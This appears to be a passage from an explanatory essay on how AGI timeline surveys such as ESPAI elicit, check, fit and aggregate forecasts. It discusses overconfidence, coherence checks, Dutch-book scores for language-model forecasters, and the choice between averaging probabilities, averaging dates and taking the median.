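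Answers of 50%, 50% and 50% imply that AGI has an even chance of arriving in the first ten years and no chance in the following thirty. Hardly anyone believes this, and the respondent more likely means "I have no idea". Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, describes an unreasonably large number of 50% answers in economic surveys that ask for probabilities. Some of these answers seem to carry no information, and taking them all at face value biases any average. Deleting them all would be just as crude, since some people do think an event has an even chance. Three equal answers to a timeline question are easier to interpret than a single 50%, because taken literally they imply such a strange hazard.

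An analyst should ask the respondent about odd answers but not reject those answers. Otherwise the published results would contain only opinions the analyst already found reasonable.

### Ranges that are too narrow

A forecast with a sensible hazard can still be overconfident. A respondent's 10% and 90% dates enclose 80% of her probability, so if she made a hundred such forecasts about different events, about eighty of the outcomes should fall inside her ranges. Nobody can test this on AGI, so the evidence comes from other topics, and in most of them people's ranges are much too narrow.

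In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman asked people to estimate quantities such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. When people gave one range that they were 80% sure contained the answer, roughly 40% of the ranges did. When people answered separate questions about a low figure and a high one, closer to 60% of the ranges contained the answer, and asking for a median as well tended to help further. Soll and Klayman suggest that each new question makes people search their memory again and find different evidence.

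This is mildly good news for ESPAI, which asks for the 10%, 50% and 90% dates separately. But even with the better formats, people's 80% ranges contained the true answer less than 80% of the time, and some ranges were only 40% as wide as they needed to be. A forecaster that overconfident, whose 10% and 90% dates are 5 and 50 years away, would need a range more than 110 years wide. Trivia is a poor guide to the exact correction, since people half remember the answers and have nothing comparable to remember about AGI.

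David Budescu and Ning Du tested coherence and calibration together in *Coherence and Consistency of Investors' Probability Judgments* (2007). Participants forecast the future prices of real stocks, both by giving probabilities for stated prices and by giving ranges that they were 50%, 70% or 90% sure of. The two kinds of answer agreed fairly well, but the ranges were miscalibrated. The 70% ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should, but the 90% ranges contained it too rarely and the 50% ranges too often. Participants did not vary the width of their ranges enough between confidence levels.

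If the same pattern holds for AI timelines, a respondent's 25% and 75% dates may be more trustworthy than her 5% and 95% dates, even when all of them are in the correct order. Steinhardt's AI benchmark forecasts, which gave too little probability to fast progress, also suggest this.

Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge tried a different format in *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment* (2010). They divided the whole range of possible answers into intervals and asked people to give each interval a probability, adding up to 100%. They then calculated a 90% range from these probabilities. When people forecast the local temperature a month ahead, the outcome fell within about 30% of the ranges they stated directly and about three-quarters of the calculated ones. The advantage persisted with intervals of different widths. People who had used the new format also gave better ranges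 when they went back to stating them directly.

*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compares the same two approaches and notes that forecasting tournaments have commonly used the one with intervals. For AGI, the intervals would be "already", a series of future periods and "never". This format makes people consider every outcome, including those they would otherwise forget.

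Part of the improvement may come from the pull towards equal probabilities that Fox and Clemen found. This pull widens ranges, which raises the hit rate of anyone whose ranges are too narrow, even if they haven't thought any harder. But the later improvement in directly stated ranges suggests that some people did learn something.

### Showing people their own curve

ESPAI's respondents entered numbers and, as AI Impacts points out, never saw the curves that analysts later fitted to their answers. Specialists who collect expert judgments for engineering or medicine usually show the experts the fitted curves.

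One widely used procedure is SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed. In a common version, a trained facilitator takes a small group of experts through these steps:

1. Each expert privately writes down a lowest and a highest plausible value, before anyone mentions a central one.
2. Each expert gives a median, chosen so that the truth is equally likely to be above or below it.
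3. Each expert splits the two halves again, which gives the 25% and 75% points.
4. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows the curves to the group.
5. The experts discuss their differences and agree on one distribution that a rational, impartial observer of the discussion might hold.
6. The facilitator reads out figures that the experts didn't supply, such as the 5% and 95% points of the agreed curve, and adjusts the curve if they object.

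For AGI, the first step needs to change, because an expert who thinks AGI may be impossible has no highest plausible date. The facilitator could ask about the chance of AGI and its date separately, as LEAP did, and use SHELF only for the date. The full procedure takes hours of experts' time, so a survey of thousands can't use it.

Software can do the part of this check that is done in private. AI Impacts' reanalysis of ESPAI mentions MakeDistribution, a website where a user enters points and sees a smooth curve through them. A survey form could do the same and describe the curve in words. It might show the respondent who gave 5, 20 and 50 years that her answers imply about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years, and that after fifty years without AGI she would expect to wait another eleven. She could then accept these figures or change her answers.

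One objection to prompting is that it makes answers consistent without improving the beliefs behind them. Suppose a form tells Igor, who gave 20%, 60% and 50%, that his last figure can't be lower than the one before. He can continue most quickly by changing 50% to 60%, which satisfies the form but again implies that AGI has no chance of arriving in the twenty years between the last two dates. The survey then loses its only sign that Igor was confused. Budescu and Du's investors also show that people can be quite consistent and still miscalibrated.

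Showing the respondent a curve on the screen carries a further risk, because the respondent supplied only three points and the rest comes from a formula the analyst chose. Someone with no opinion about the 2060s will probably accept whatever the curve shows for that decade, and the analyst may then report it as the respondent's own view.

The objection is much weaker for people who misread the question. Hana has a belief, but her answers misstate it. Showing her that they make AGI less likely by year 20 than by year 10 lets her correct them, and this doesn't require assuming that her beliefs improve. In ESPAI, falling answers clustered in a small group of people, which suggests that such a check would probably help most of those whose answers Grace and colleagues removed.

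The wording of the prompt can limit the harm to everyone else. An error message that blocks the next page encourages respondents to make the smallest change that gets them past it. A neutral question, such as "You gave 60% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. Which is closer to what you think?", doesn't hint at which figure to change. It should include "I'm not sure" as an answer. The survey should store the original figures next to the revised ones, so that an analyst can see whether prompting moved the group's median or only removed the inconsistencies.

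Researchers could test whether the revised answers are also more accurate by asking about nearer events. They could ask when AI will reach a series of benchmark scores over the next two years, show a random half of the respondents their implied curves, and score everyone's forecasts at the end. If the two halves are equally accurate, the curves improved the data only by catching misreadings. That would still justify the extra screen, but it wouldn't justify more confidence in the forecasts.

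## Checking answers across questions and over time

A respondent's dates for AGI can be consistent with each other but conflict with her dates for superintelligence, or with her answers from three years ago. Finding such conflicts requires more assumptions than checking one set of quantiles, because the analyst has to decide how the events are related and what the respondent could have learned since her earlier answers.

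### Weak AGI, AGI and superintelligence

If superintelligence requires AGI and AGI requires weak AGI, then by the rule for nested events, the probability of arrival by a given date can't rise from weak AGI to AGI to superintelligence. Mona gives probabilities of 70%, 40% and 15% by 2035, and Nils gives 70%, 40% and 39%. Both follow the rule, but 39 ÷ 40 is 97.5%, so Nils is almost certain that if AGI arrives by 2035, superintelligence will too, even if AGI arrives only months before the deadline. An analyst should ask him whether he means that.

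A milestone whose name makes it sound harder than another may not include all of the other's requirements. Of Metaculus's two AGI questions, only the easier one includes the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A system could therefore meet the harder question's criteria first, so a forecaster who gives that question a slightly earlier date hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

### Adding up stages

Some people estimate the date of AGI in stages, such as five years to weak AGI and another five from there to AGI. Adding the medians of the two stages usually gives the wrong median for the total, so the sum is not a reliable check on their overall median.

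Suppose each stage has a constant yearly chance of finishing and a median of five years. If the stages are independent, the chance of finishing both within *t* years is

1 − 2^(−*t*/5) × (1 + 0.139*t*),

where 0.139 is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 5. This reaches 50% after about 12.1 years. If the stages move in perfect step, so that a slow first stage always means an equally slow second one, the quantiles do add up and the median is 10 years.

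| Date for both stages | Perfect step | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 years | 3.8 years |
| 50% | 10 years | 12.1 years |
| 90% | 33.2 years | 28.1 years |

The median is later if the stages are independent because each stage can run very late but can't take less than zero time, and one slow stage is enough to delay the total. The proportional difference is largest for the early dates. A forecaster who adds the two stages' 10% dates gets 1.5 years, less than half the correct figure if the stages are independent. The stages' averages always add up to the average of the total, here 14.4 years, but few surveys ask for averages.

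A respondent who gives medians of 5 years for each stage and 11 years overall may be consistent, since most people would expect some link between the stages. With contrived links, the overall median could be anything from 5 to 20 years without contradiction. It would be 20, for example, if both stages ran late in half of all cases, and one was extremely late whenever the other was only slightly late. Such a link is implausible, but it is possible, so an answer of 15 years is a reason to ask how the respondent thinks the stages are linked, not proof of a contradiction.

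### Metaculus's question about the gap

Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) asks directly how long the second stage, from weak AGI to superintelligence, will take. It counts an AI as superintelligent if the AI can do, or learn within a week to do, any task humans could do in 2021, at least as well as the best humans. Such an AI could presumably pass all the tests in the question on general AI, so superintelligence shouldn't arrive before general AI.

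Different users wrote the questions, which may be why the definitions fit together only loosely. Anthony (2020) set the conditions for weak AGI in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and casens (2021) set those for the gap. The median answer to casens's question was 42.2 months in November 2024 and has since fallen by a third.

| Forecast made | Weak AGI, median | Gap, median | The two medians added | General AI, median |
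|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Oct 2027 | 42.2 months | Apr 2031 | not shown |
| October 2025 | Oct 2027 | 32.8 months | Jul 2030 | Jun 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | Sep 2027 | 28.1 months | Jan 2030 | Nov 2030 |

In both rows that allow a comparison, simple addition puts superintelligence before general AI, by almost three years in October 2025 and by ten months in the latest figures. But the gap has a very long upper tail. Metaculus gives its middle half as 8 to 117 months, and in 2025 the community put a 12% probability on more than 50 years. Interpolating between the published quartiles and treating the two stages as independent puts the events in the right order. On the latest figures, the median for superintelligence is then roughly the start of 2032, more than a year after general AI.

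The latest figures are therefore consistent as long as the stages aren't too closely linked. The October 2025 figures left hardly any room for such a link. For those figures, the same rough calculation puts superintelligence in mid-2033, practically the same as the median for general AI, and any tendency for a late weak AGI to go with a long gap would make that date earlier still. Such a tendency seems likely, because someone who expects slow progress will expect it in both stages.

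This still doesn't show that any individual forecaster was inconsistent. The latest gap figure comes from 357 people and the weak AGI figure from about 1,800, so many of those who forecast weak AGI did not forecast the gap.

### When AGI fails to arrive

Coherence also constrains how a forecast should change as the years pass. Suppose a forecaster gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by now, and it hasn't arrived. Her new median splits the remaining 90% in half, so it is the date at which her old cumulative probability reached 10% + 45%, or 55%. In general, if a share *e* of the original probability was on dates that have passed, the new date for a probability *q* is the old date for *e* + (1 − *e*)*q*.

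Ana gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. After five years without AGI, her median is her old 55% date, which is 23.75 years from the start if we draw a straight line between her answers. Her median date has moved almost four years later, though she hasn't changed her mind about anything, and her median wait has fallen from 20 years to 18.75.

With a constant hazard, the median moves back a full year for every year that passes without AGI. The joke that AGI is always twenty years away therefore describes a coherent forecast, with a yearly chance of about 3.4%. A forecaster who gives a later median isn't necessarily admitting an error. One can tell whether she has changed her mind by comparing her new median with the one her old forecast implies once the years that have passed without AGI are ruled out.

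A coherent forecaster can expect many small revisions in one direction as long as a rare large one in the other direction balances them. Ana's chance of AGI within the original 20 years was 50%. After five years without AGI it is 40 ÷ 90, or 44%, which she could have worked out on the first day. But there was also a 10% chance that AGI would arrive in those five years and raise the figure to 100%. The average over both cases is 0.9 × 44.4% + 0.1 × 100%, which equals her original 50%. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work from the same year that found language models breaking a version of it when researchers repeatedly sampled their predictions.

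New evidence can easily outweigh the effect of waiting. Between its two 2026 readings, the Metaculus median for weak AGI moved nearly ten months earlier. If 5% of the probability had expired in between, waiting alone would have moved the median four or five months later. The shift due to forecasters changing their minds would then have been about 14 months, roughly 50% more than the published medians suggest. The 5% is illustrative, because under the platform's backdating rule, probability on past dates does not simply expire.

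### Asking the same people again

Different people answer ESPAI in each round, so it can't show how individuals revise their forecasts. To study this, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from the 2016 round more than three years later, in 2019. Of these, 84 replied and 49 gave answers that could be matched with their earlier ones, all in the same format as before.

The 49 respondents' combined 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. If the chance of HLMI arriving was the same each year, the passage of time alone would explain about three of those fourteen years. The other eleven look like a real loss of confidence, but tests on the whole curves found no statistically significant change. With so few people and such widely varying answers, that result can't show that opinions were stable.

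Zhang and colleagues also tested the raw answers separately by format. The difference was statistically significant among people who gave probabilities (p = 0.03) but not among people who named years (p = 0.86). The significant result is weak evidence, since it is the stronger of two results and comes from a small group.

Comparing a respondent's answers over time also needs care because the probability question asks about 10, 20 and 40 years *from now*. A respondent who answers 10%, 30% and 50% in two surveys three years apart has moved all her dates three years later. If her beliefs hadn't changed, she should have raised the first figure to about 13%.

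LEAP has many more people to compare. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer, in which panelists assigned probabilities to levels of impact AI might have by 2040. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% gave a second forecast within one level of their first, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one level.

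The experts' average rose by only 0.2 levels, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, although a quarter of the people moved by more than one level, the distance from credit cards to electricity. Many of them moved in opposite directions. "Within one level" is also a generous standard of stability, because a person can change which level they think most likely and still meet it. The share of experts who chose level 8 as the most likely rose from 38% to 53%, and a switch from an adjacent level would count as stable.

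Nine months of AI news gave panelists good reasons to change their answers, and the published figures don't distinguish those changes from random variation. To measure the random variation, the institute could ask some panelists the same question again after a week or two, when little has happened. If a quarter of them changed their answers by more than one level, most of the nine-month movement would be random variation. The question is also about impact by a fixed year, and people's dates for AGI may be more or less stable than their answers to it.

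### Inconsistent groups and inconsistent people

ESPAI's format effect and the gap between HLMI and FAOL answers are both differences between randomly assigned groups, so neither shows that any one AI researcher gave conflicting answers. They do show that the measure is unstable and that some researchers would have answered differently on the other form, but not how many, or whether those researchers would have stood by both answers if they had seen them together.

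Zhang and colleagues also found the format effect between random groups. They report that people who were asked to name years gave timelines 57% shorter, but their regression coefficient is −0.57 on a logarithmic scale. Since *e*^(−0.57) is about 0.57, the timelines were 57% *as long*, or 43% shorter, which is close to the halving in ESPAI.

Conversely, the two question wordings could produce identical medians even if every respondent was inconsistent, for example if half gave earlier dates when asked for years and the other half gave later ones.

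To learn about individuals, a pollster has to ask the same person in both formats. Asking twice in one sitting would mostly test whether people can remember their first answer and do the arithmetic. A better design spreads the questions over two sessions two or three weeks apart and assigns people at random to four groups:

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Years | Years |
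| 2 | Probabilities | Probabilities |
| 3 | Years | Probabilities |
| 4 | Probabilities | Years |

Groups 1 and 2 show how much people's answers vary when the question stays the same. If the answers in groups 3 and 4 differ no more than that, the format isn't causing individuals to contradict themselves. If they differ more, and in the direction ESPAI found, the format is causing contradictions. Using both orders also shows whether the first format affects the second answer. At the end, the pollster should show people in groups 3 and 4 both of their answers and ask which they prefer. No ESPAI round has done this, and it would be better evidence of which format to trust than another comparison of groups.

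### Measuring inconsistency with bets

A forecaster whose answers contradict each other by one percentage point shouldn't count the same as one whose answers do so by forty. One way to measure the size of a contradiction is by how much a bettor could win for certain from a forecaster who trades at her own probabilities.

A bettor could make a guaranteed profit from the respondent who gave AGI a 40% chance by 2035 and 30% by 2045. He sells her a contract for 40 cents that pays a dollar if AGI arrives by 2035, and buys one from her for 30 cents that pays a dollar if it arrives by 2045. This leaves him 10 cents ahead. If AGI arrives by 2035, the two payouts cancel out. If it arrives in the following ten years, he gains another dollar. If it arrives later or never, neither contract pays and he keeps the 10 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the mathematician Bruno de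 Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this into a score for AI systems that make forecasts. Their bettor trades under a rule that pays ln(*new* ÷ *old*) for moving the price of a statement that turns out true, and the same for the chance of "no" if it turns out false. The score is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee. For an event with probability *p* and its opposite with probability *r*, it is

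−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *r*)) + √((1 − *p*)*r*)).

Answers of 50% and 60%, which add up to 110% instead of 100%, score about 0.01, while 50% and 51% score only 0.0001. Small inconsistencies therefore barely raise the score. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if it scores 0.01 or more. The answers of 40% by 2035 and 30% by 2045 narrowly fail, with a score of about 0.011, and the bettor does best by moving both to roughly 35%. Errors near 0% or 100% raise the score more. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss the correct total by ten points, but they score 0.057. This suits timelines, because the difference between 1% and 10% for an early date matters a lot.

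The researchers applied ten such checks to forecasters built on eight language models. They compared the consistency scores with the forecasters' Brier scores, which measure accuracy, on questions from prediction markets and questions based on news articles. A positive correlation in the table means more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | Market questions | News questions |
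|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| An event is no likelier than one it implies | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Chance of A, times chance of B given A, equals chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Checks on conditional probabilities were the best guide to accuracy. For AGI, such a check might use the chance of AGI by 2035, the chance of superintelligence by 2040 if that happens, and the chance of both. The implication rule, which timeline analysts use most, was only weakly related to accuracy. Even o1-mini, then a strong reasoning model, broke the implication rule in 27% of the market cases and failed the simplest check, on an event and its opposite, in 58%.

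### Whether consistency tracks accuracy

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that consistency and accuracy are correlated partly because better models are better at both. They also tried to use the correlation to improve forecasts, with a program that asked a model several related questions and adjusted the answers until no bettor could profit from inconsistencies among them. The model became more consistent on the checks they had targeted, but its accuracy did not reliably improve. A forecaster can pass several of the checks without knowing anything about the subject by answering 50% to every question.

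Later studies have found the same split. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about the next day's stock returns, with each question in a separate session. Their score is simpler. It is the profit per dollar staked, which equals the largest change that any one probability needs to reach the nearest coherent forecast. For the answers of 40% and 30%, it would be 0.05. The models' scores ranged from 0.002 to 0.2, a factor of about 100, while their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91, so the more coherent models were usually more accurate, but only slightly.

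The models' answers were less coherent when questions linked two stocks or several days, and irrelevant details in the prompt could raise incoherence tenfold. This may explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reached the more favourable conclusion that most models already handle nested and mutually exclusive markets reliably. The way questions are asked seems to affect models about as much as it affects ESPAI respondents.

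Training a model for accuracy can also make it more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that after a small model was trained on the outcomes of past questions, the guaranteed profit available from its inconsistent forecasts fell by 15% on Paleka and colleagues' set of questions about events up to 2028. It fell by 67% on the implication rule, but the model got worse at giving an event and its opposite probabilities that sum to 100%.

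The most useful result for surveys comes from Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They compared several ways of repairing inconsistent forecasts by GPT-5.1:

| Repair | Inconsistency | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent figures | Gone | 2.8% lower |
| Ask an untrained model to reconcile the forecasts | Gone | 4.0% higher |
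| A trained model reads the forecasts and the reasoning behind them | 82% to 90% lower | 9.3% lower |
| The same without the reasoning | Not compared here | 2.7% lower |

Perfect consistency was easy to achieve but helped little, and one way of achieving it did harm. Most of the gain came from using the reasons behind the numbers to judge which of two conflicting answers was better. A pollster who finds a conflict could do the same by asking the respondent to explain both answers before changing either.

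It is less clear whether any of this applies to AGI, because all these accuracy scores come from questions that resolved within days or months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. It adds that they did significantly worse on conditional questions about a year earlier, and that nobody knows how well they do over decades. It also describes AI progress as an anomaly that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated year after year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems that year. If forecasters all underestimate the pace of AI, they can put every milestone in the right order and pass every check while still giving dates that are all too late.

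## Fitting curves and combining respondents

After removing unusable answers, an ESPAI analyst has three points for each respondent and needs one curve for the whole group. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves. In 2024, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts and varied both steps. Changing how he fitted the curves made very little difference to the group's forecast, but changing how he combined them made a large difference.

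Fitting a full curve to each person's answers lets an analyst read off a probability for any date. This makes it possible to combine ESPAI's respondents, half of whom gave dates and half probabilities, which can't be averaged together. It also helps when questions cover different dates. The task question asks about 40 years ahead, while the occupation question asks about 50, and each new survey round asks about different calendar years. For a single question in a single format, an analyst can skip the curves, and Adamczewski thinks it may be better to report the raw answers.

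### From three answers to a curve

A gamma curve has two parameters. The scale stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape controls how the probability is spread over the wait. Changing the scale multiplies the wait until every date by the same factor, so only the shape can change the ratio of one wait to another. Because the shape is a single number, it can't set two of these ratios independently. Matching the curve to a respondent's 10% and 50% dates therefore also determines its 90% date.

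Ana's answers of 5, 20 and 50 years happen to fit a gamma curve well. With a shape of 1.5 and a median of 20 years, the curve reaches 10% at 4.9 years and 90% at 52.8. Olga, another imaginary respondent, answers 10, 20 and 150 years, because she thinks AGI will come fairly soon if today's methods work and very late if they fail. A gamma curve through her first two points reaches 90% at 35 years instead of 150.

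When no curve fits exactly, the analyst picks the one with the smallest total error. The formula for that error is the loss function. If *p* is the stated probability at a point and *q* the fitted one, two common choices are:

- squared error, the sum of (*p* − *q*)² over the three points
- log loss, the sum of −[*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)] over the three points

Earlier ESPAI analyses used squared error to fit curves. Adamczewski gives the example of a respondent who put a 90% chance on an event happening within 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The odds rose 777-fold, from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1. (The published 99.98% omits further decimals.) The curve nearly eliminated the respondent's 10% chance of a longer wait.

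Squared error hardly penalises this. A fitted curve can exceed a stated 90% by at most ten percentage points, which adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the squared error, the same as turning 50% into 60%. If overshooting the 90% point lets the curve match the other two exactly, doing so often gives the smallest total error. Similarly, a curve can fall below a stated 10% by at most ten points. At the 50% point, it can be off by as much as 50 points either way, so ignoring that answer can add much more error. This explains why the neglected answer in the worst fits was always the 10% or the 90%.

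Log loss penalises the same error about as heavily as turning a stated 50% into 90%. With log loss, the outer answers were no longer ignored in the fitted curves. Adamczewski informally estimated that squared error had produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data, though most of the other curves were close to the ones fitted with log loss.

He also tried "flexible" curves of his own design, which pass through all three points. Their mathematics is proprietary but the fitted curves are public, so other researchers can check his results but cannot derive the curves themselves. Weibull and generalised gamma curves were other alternatives.

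None of these choices changed the group curve much. Adamczewski writes that he doesn't fully understand why, though he notes that most of the original fits were acceptable. Averaging probably explains much of this. Ignoring a 90% answer can change the odds enormously, but it raises the probability by at most ten percentage points. If 15% of the curves were ten points too high at some date, the group average would be only 1.5 points too high. The poor fits matter more for estimating what an individual respondent believes about the tails.

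Some answers barely constrain the fitted curve. At least 15% of the people asked for probabilities of FAOL gave 0% for 50 years ahead, and presumably for the two earlier dates. A curve that stays near zero for 50 years fits these answers perfectly, whether it reaches 50% after 100 years or 100,000.

### Two forecasters and three averages

Pavel and Quentin each think AGI has a constant yearly chance of arriving if it hasn't already. Pavel's median is 5 years and Quentin's is 50. An analyst can combine them by averaging their probabilities at each date, which gives a cumulative probability after *t* years of

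1 − ½ × (2^(−*t*/5) + 2^(−*t*/50)).

The analyst can also average the two respondents' dates at each probability, for example their two 10% dates. A third method is to take the geometric mean of their odds. The analyst converts each respondent's probability *p* into odds of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), multiplies the two odds, takes the square root and converts the result back into a probability.

| | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
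|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel | 0.8 years | 5 years | 17 years |
| Quentin | 7.6 years | 50 years | 166 years |
| Average of probabilities | 1.4 years | 13 years | 116 years |
| Average of dates | 4.2 years | 27.5 years | 91 years |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3 years | 13 years | 35 years |

The 10% date under the first method depends almost entirely on Pavel. He gives an 18% chance that AGI arrives within 1.4 years and Quentin gives 2%, so Pavel supplies nine of the ten percentage points in the average. Replacing Quentin with someone certain that AGI will never arrive would move the 10% date only from 1.4 years to 1.6. The 90% date, 116 years, depends just as much on Quentin, because by then Pavel has practically no probability left and the remaining 10% in the average is all Quentin's.

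A group's early dates can thus come mainly from a minority of respondents. Grace and colleagues published a 10% date of 2027 for HLMI, but this doesn't mean that a typical respondent gave it a 10% chance of arriving by then.

Averaging the dates gives a median wait of 27.5 years, about double the 13 years from averaging the probabilities, but both methods give a mean wait of about 40 years. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that the means are always equal and that averaging the dates always gives the narrower distribution. Here the standard deviation is 40 years when averaging the dates and 61 when averaging the probabilities.

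Averaging dates works poorly on real survey data because a few enormous answers dominate the mean. In ESPAI's 2023 round, the mean number of years until a 10% chance of FAOL was about 508,000.

### Odds and answers of zero

Some people favour the geometric mean of odds because it is sensitive to differences between small probabilities. Adamczewski gives the example of two forecasters who say 1% and 10%, for an ordinary average of 5.5%. If the first forecaster says 0.1% instead, a tenfold change, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

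The same sensitivity makes it unusable for ESPAI. A probability of 0% has odds of zero, and zero times anything is zero, so one such answer sets the group's probability to 0% however many people disagree. One answer of 100% likewise sets it to 100%, and a group that contains both has no defined result. Many respondents typed 0% or 100%, and many fitted curves come so close to these values that a computer stores them as exactly 0% or 100%. Computers also store tiny numbers much more precisely than numbers just below one. A probability of one in a billion billion is stored as a number above zero, but one minus that probability is rounded up to exactly 100%, which gives very confident early forecasts an accidental advantage.

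An analyst could still use the method by replacing extreme answers with milder ones. Suppose half a group says 10% and the other half 0%. Replacing the zeros with 1% gives a combined figure of 3.2%, while 0.1% gives 1.0% and 0.01% gives 0.3%. The result then depends mostly on the analyst's choice, so Adamczewski rejected this approach for a headline figure.

He did use it to show how heavily ordinary averaging discounts extreme views. For both HLMI and FAOL, the average of probabilities roughly matched the geometric mean of odds calculated after raising every answer below 10% to 10% and lowering every answer above 90% to 90%. He considers that a lot of information to discard, since the survey itself asks for 10% and 90% dates.

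### Medians and minorities

Using the median avoids these problems. The analyst takes the median of everyone's probabilities for each date. Taking the median of everyone's dates for each probability gives the same curve, and Adamczewski chose the median mainly for that convenience. He suspected that this equivalence was a theorem but hadn't found a proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that the two methods are equivalent under certain conditions.

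Pavel and Quentin show why the conditions are needed. With only two people, the median is usually taken as the average of their two values. The median of their probabilities then gives 13 years, while the median of their dates gives 27.5. The two methods agree once we add Rosa, who has a constant yearly chance and a median of 20 years. Her probability is in the middle at every date, so the median curve is hers, with a 10% date of 3 years and a 90% date of 66. Averaging the three people's probabilities instead gives a 10% date of 1.8 years and a 90% date of 96.

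In a large survey, the median respondent can differ from date to date, so the median curve may not match anyone's forecast. It tends to put less probability than the average curve on very early and very late dates, because a minority with extreme views affects the median only by changing which respondent is in the middle.

This matters most for the chance that AGI already exists. Suppose 22 of 100 respondents are certain that it does, which is about the share who chose that answer in the Cybernews survey. The other 78 give it no chance of existing today, and all of them assume a constant hazard rate with a median arrival 20 years from now.

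| | Chance that AGI exists today | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 22% | 12.8 years |
| Median | 0% | 20 years |

The median drops the 22%, as it does whenever fewer than half of the respondents give any probability to the present. It can also exaggerate a view that a bare majority holds. If 51 of 100 people gave the present a 5% chance and 49 gave it none, the median would be 5% and the average about 2.6%. The same happens with "never". If 30 of 100 people are certain that AGI is impossible and the rest are certain that it will come eventually, the average levels off at 70% while the median rises to 100%.

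ESPAI's data follow this pattern. For HLMI, FAOL and all four named occupations, Adamczewski found that the median curve started below the average and later rose above it. Opinion on FAOL was especially divided, while HLMI showed no such split. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority gave FAOL very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents was near 0% and another near 100%, with fewer between them.

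When opinion is this polarised, a few respondents can change the median drastically. If 51 people say 2% and 49 say 98%, the median is 2%. If two people switch from 2% to 98%, the median jumps to 98%, while the average moves only from 49% to 51%. Adamczewski rates the impact of choosing the median as high, and his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low".

### Evidence from other forecasts

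In research on other subjects, *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* finds that the median is better calibrated than the average when experts are independent and each is well calibrated. If every expert's range is already the right width, averaging adds the disagreement between experts and makes the combined range too wide. AI researchers don't meet either condition very well. They read the same papers and see the same models released, and people's ranges are much too narrow on most subjects, so the extra width from averaging is useful.

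Studies of averaging dates, or quantiles in general, have reached opposite conclusions. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* tested both methods on economists' forecasts of growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and averaging quantiles did better. Averaging quantiles produces a narrower forecast than averaging probabilities, yet it did better even when the average of probabilities was already overconfident.

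In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) tested whether the combined forecasts from 49 expert judgment studies were statistically accurate. The table shows how many of the 49 failed the test at two levels of strictness.

| Method | Failed at the 5% level | Failed at the 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging quantiles | 28 | 15 |
| Averaging probabilities, all experts equal | 2 | 1 |
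| Averaging probabilities, better performers count more | 3 | 1 |

A perfectly accurate method would fail the 5% test in two or three of 49 studies by chance, so only quantile averaging did badly. The economists were forecasting quantities with long records and frequent feedback, which AGI doesn't have. Cooke's result therefore seems the better guide for timelines, and it favours averaging probabilities. The median wasn't among the three methods, so it's unclear whether its narrower curve has the same problem.

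### One date for tasks and occupations

Adamczewski's preferred curve also pools the answers about tasks and occupations. He gave the two questions equal weight by resampling the occupation answers, which were fewer, and then took the median. The first three rows below are from his table. The last is a rough estimate of what averaging the pooled answers would give, using linear interpolation between the published dates.

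| Question | Method | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI) | Gamma curves, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations (FAOL) | Gamma curves, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, merged | Flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| Both, merged (estimate) | Gamma curves, average | about 2037 | about 2080 | well after 2110 |

Grace and colleagues give 2116 for occupations, where his table has 2110. Adamczewski rewrote all the code, which may account for the six years.

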